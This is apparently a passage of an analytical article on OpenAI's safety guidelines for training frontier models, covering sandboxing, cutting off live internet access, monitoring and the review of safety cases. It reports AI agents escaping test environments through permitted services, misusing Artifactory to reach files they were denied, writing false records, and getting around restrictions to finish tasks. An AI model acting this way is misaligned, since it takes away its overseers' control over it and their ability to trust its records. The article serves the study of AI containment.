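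The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main points of the guidelines. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, repeatedly attack the sandbox with versions of the model still in training, attack every service the model can contact, and store records where nobody can edit them later. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of the finished model.

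Testing with the model in training is a good way to address the problem that a stronger model invalidates the case. The protected records would help less with the falsification that Wijk and colleagues found in July, because write-once storage prevents later changes but doesn't stop an agent from writing a false entry.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the run. Managers responsible for training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. A run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. These rules are sensible, but the reviewers listed all work for the company that wants the run to continue, so outside reviewers would add independence.

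### Training without the live internet

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. The models keep their browsers, programming tools and simulated computers, but use stored copies of web pages. Engadget reports that OpenAI considers the internet unnecessary for training and most evaluation. The restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", though OpenAI hasn't explained which safeguards would be enough. Anthropic has also disabled live web access for its internal evaluations, according to TechCentral.ie.

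In its November statement, OpenAI cites the Hugging Face incident as the reason not to rely on sandboxing alone. The company says it relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how a model will behave. When employees and customers later use the model with wider access, it relies more on alignment (training the model to act as intended) and on controls built into the product.

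OpenAI still uses isolation under this policy. The same statement describes sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. A company can have good reasons to keep a barrier that it distrusts.

One reason is that strict isolation removes the routes agents have used to escape. Most of the escapes from test environments in 2026 went through a permitted service or a badly configured network, and none of the published accounts describes an agent escaping through a hypervisor flaw. Permitting fewer connections leaves fewer services to secure and fewer settings to get wrong.

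Isolation also makes detection easier. If a sandbox isn't allowed to contact any websites, a monitor can raise an alarm at any message to the internet, rather than having to work out which requests to hundreds of permitted sites are harmful. And if no physical connection exists, an attacker gains nothing from searching harder for flaws until people or equipment carry something across the gap.

OpenAI's arrangement is less strict than that. TechCentral.ie reports that some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections, which OpenAI says makes complete isolation unfeasible for now.

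### What isolation costs

OpenAI says its stronger security has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". By August it had paused some training for two weeks, and many other workloads were still waiting to move to safer systems. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI has an interest in appearing careful, but long pauses in training are expensive for a company with competitors.

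Full physical separation would be more burdensome. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it would require research teams to work at the data centres and doubted that the added security would justify this. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI pointed out that training needs many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments, but still considered sandboxing a solvable problem.

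These drawbacks are a strong objection to keeping every AI system offline, but a weaker one to isolating the most dangerous tests. A test of whether a model can write exploits may need only a few programs and a scorer, which the testers can copy in beforehand. An assistant that books travel, however, would be useless in a sandbox that blocked it from contacting real websites.

Isolation can give an agent a reason to attack. The agent that first tried to misuse Artifactory needed files it couldn't open. OpenAI says it didn't mean to set an impossible task. Before cutting off a connection, testers should therefore check that the agent can still finish its task.

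Isolation also doesn't change what a model will try to do once it has more access. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, a blog post about the long-running model whose access OpenAI had paused, thezvi calls such controls a fine extra layer of defence. But he objects that they don't fix the underlying problem if the model is willing to get around restrictions to finish a task. OpenAI plans to release most of its models to people who will connect them to the internet, so a sandbox can contain that problem only during training and testing.
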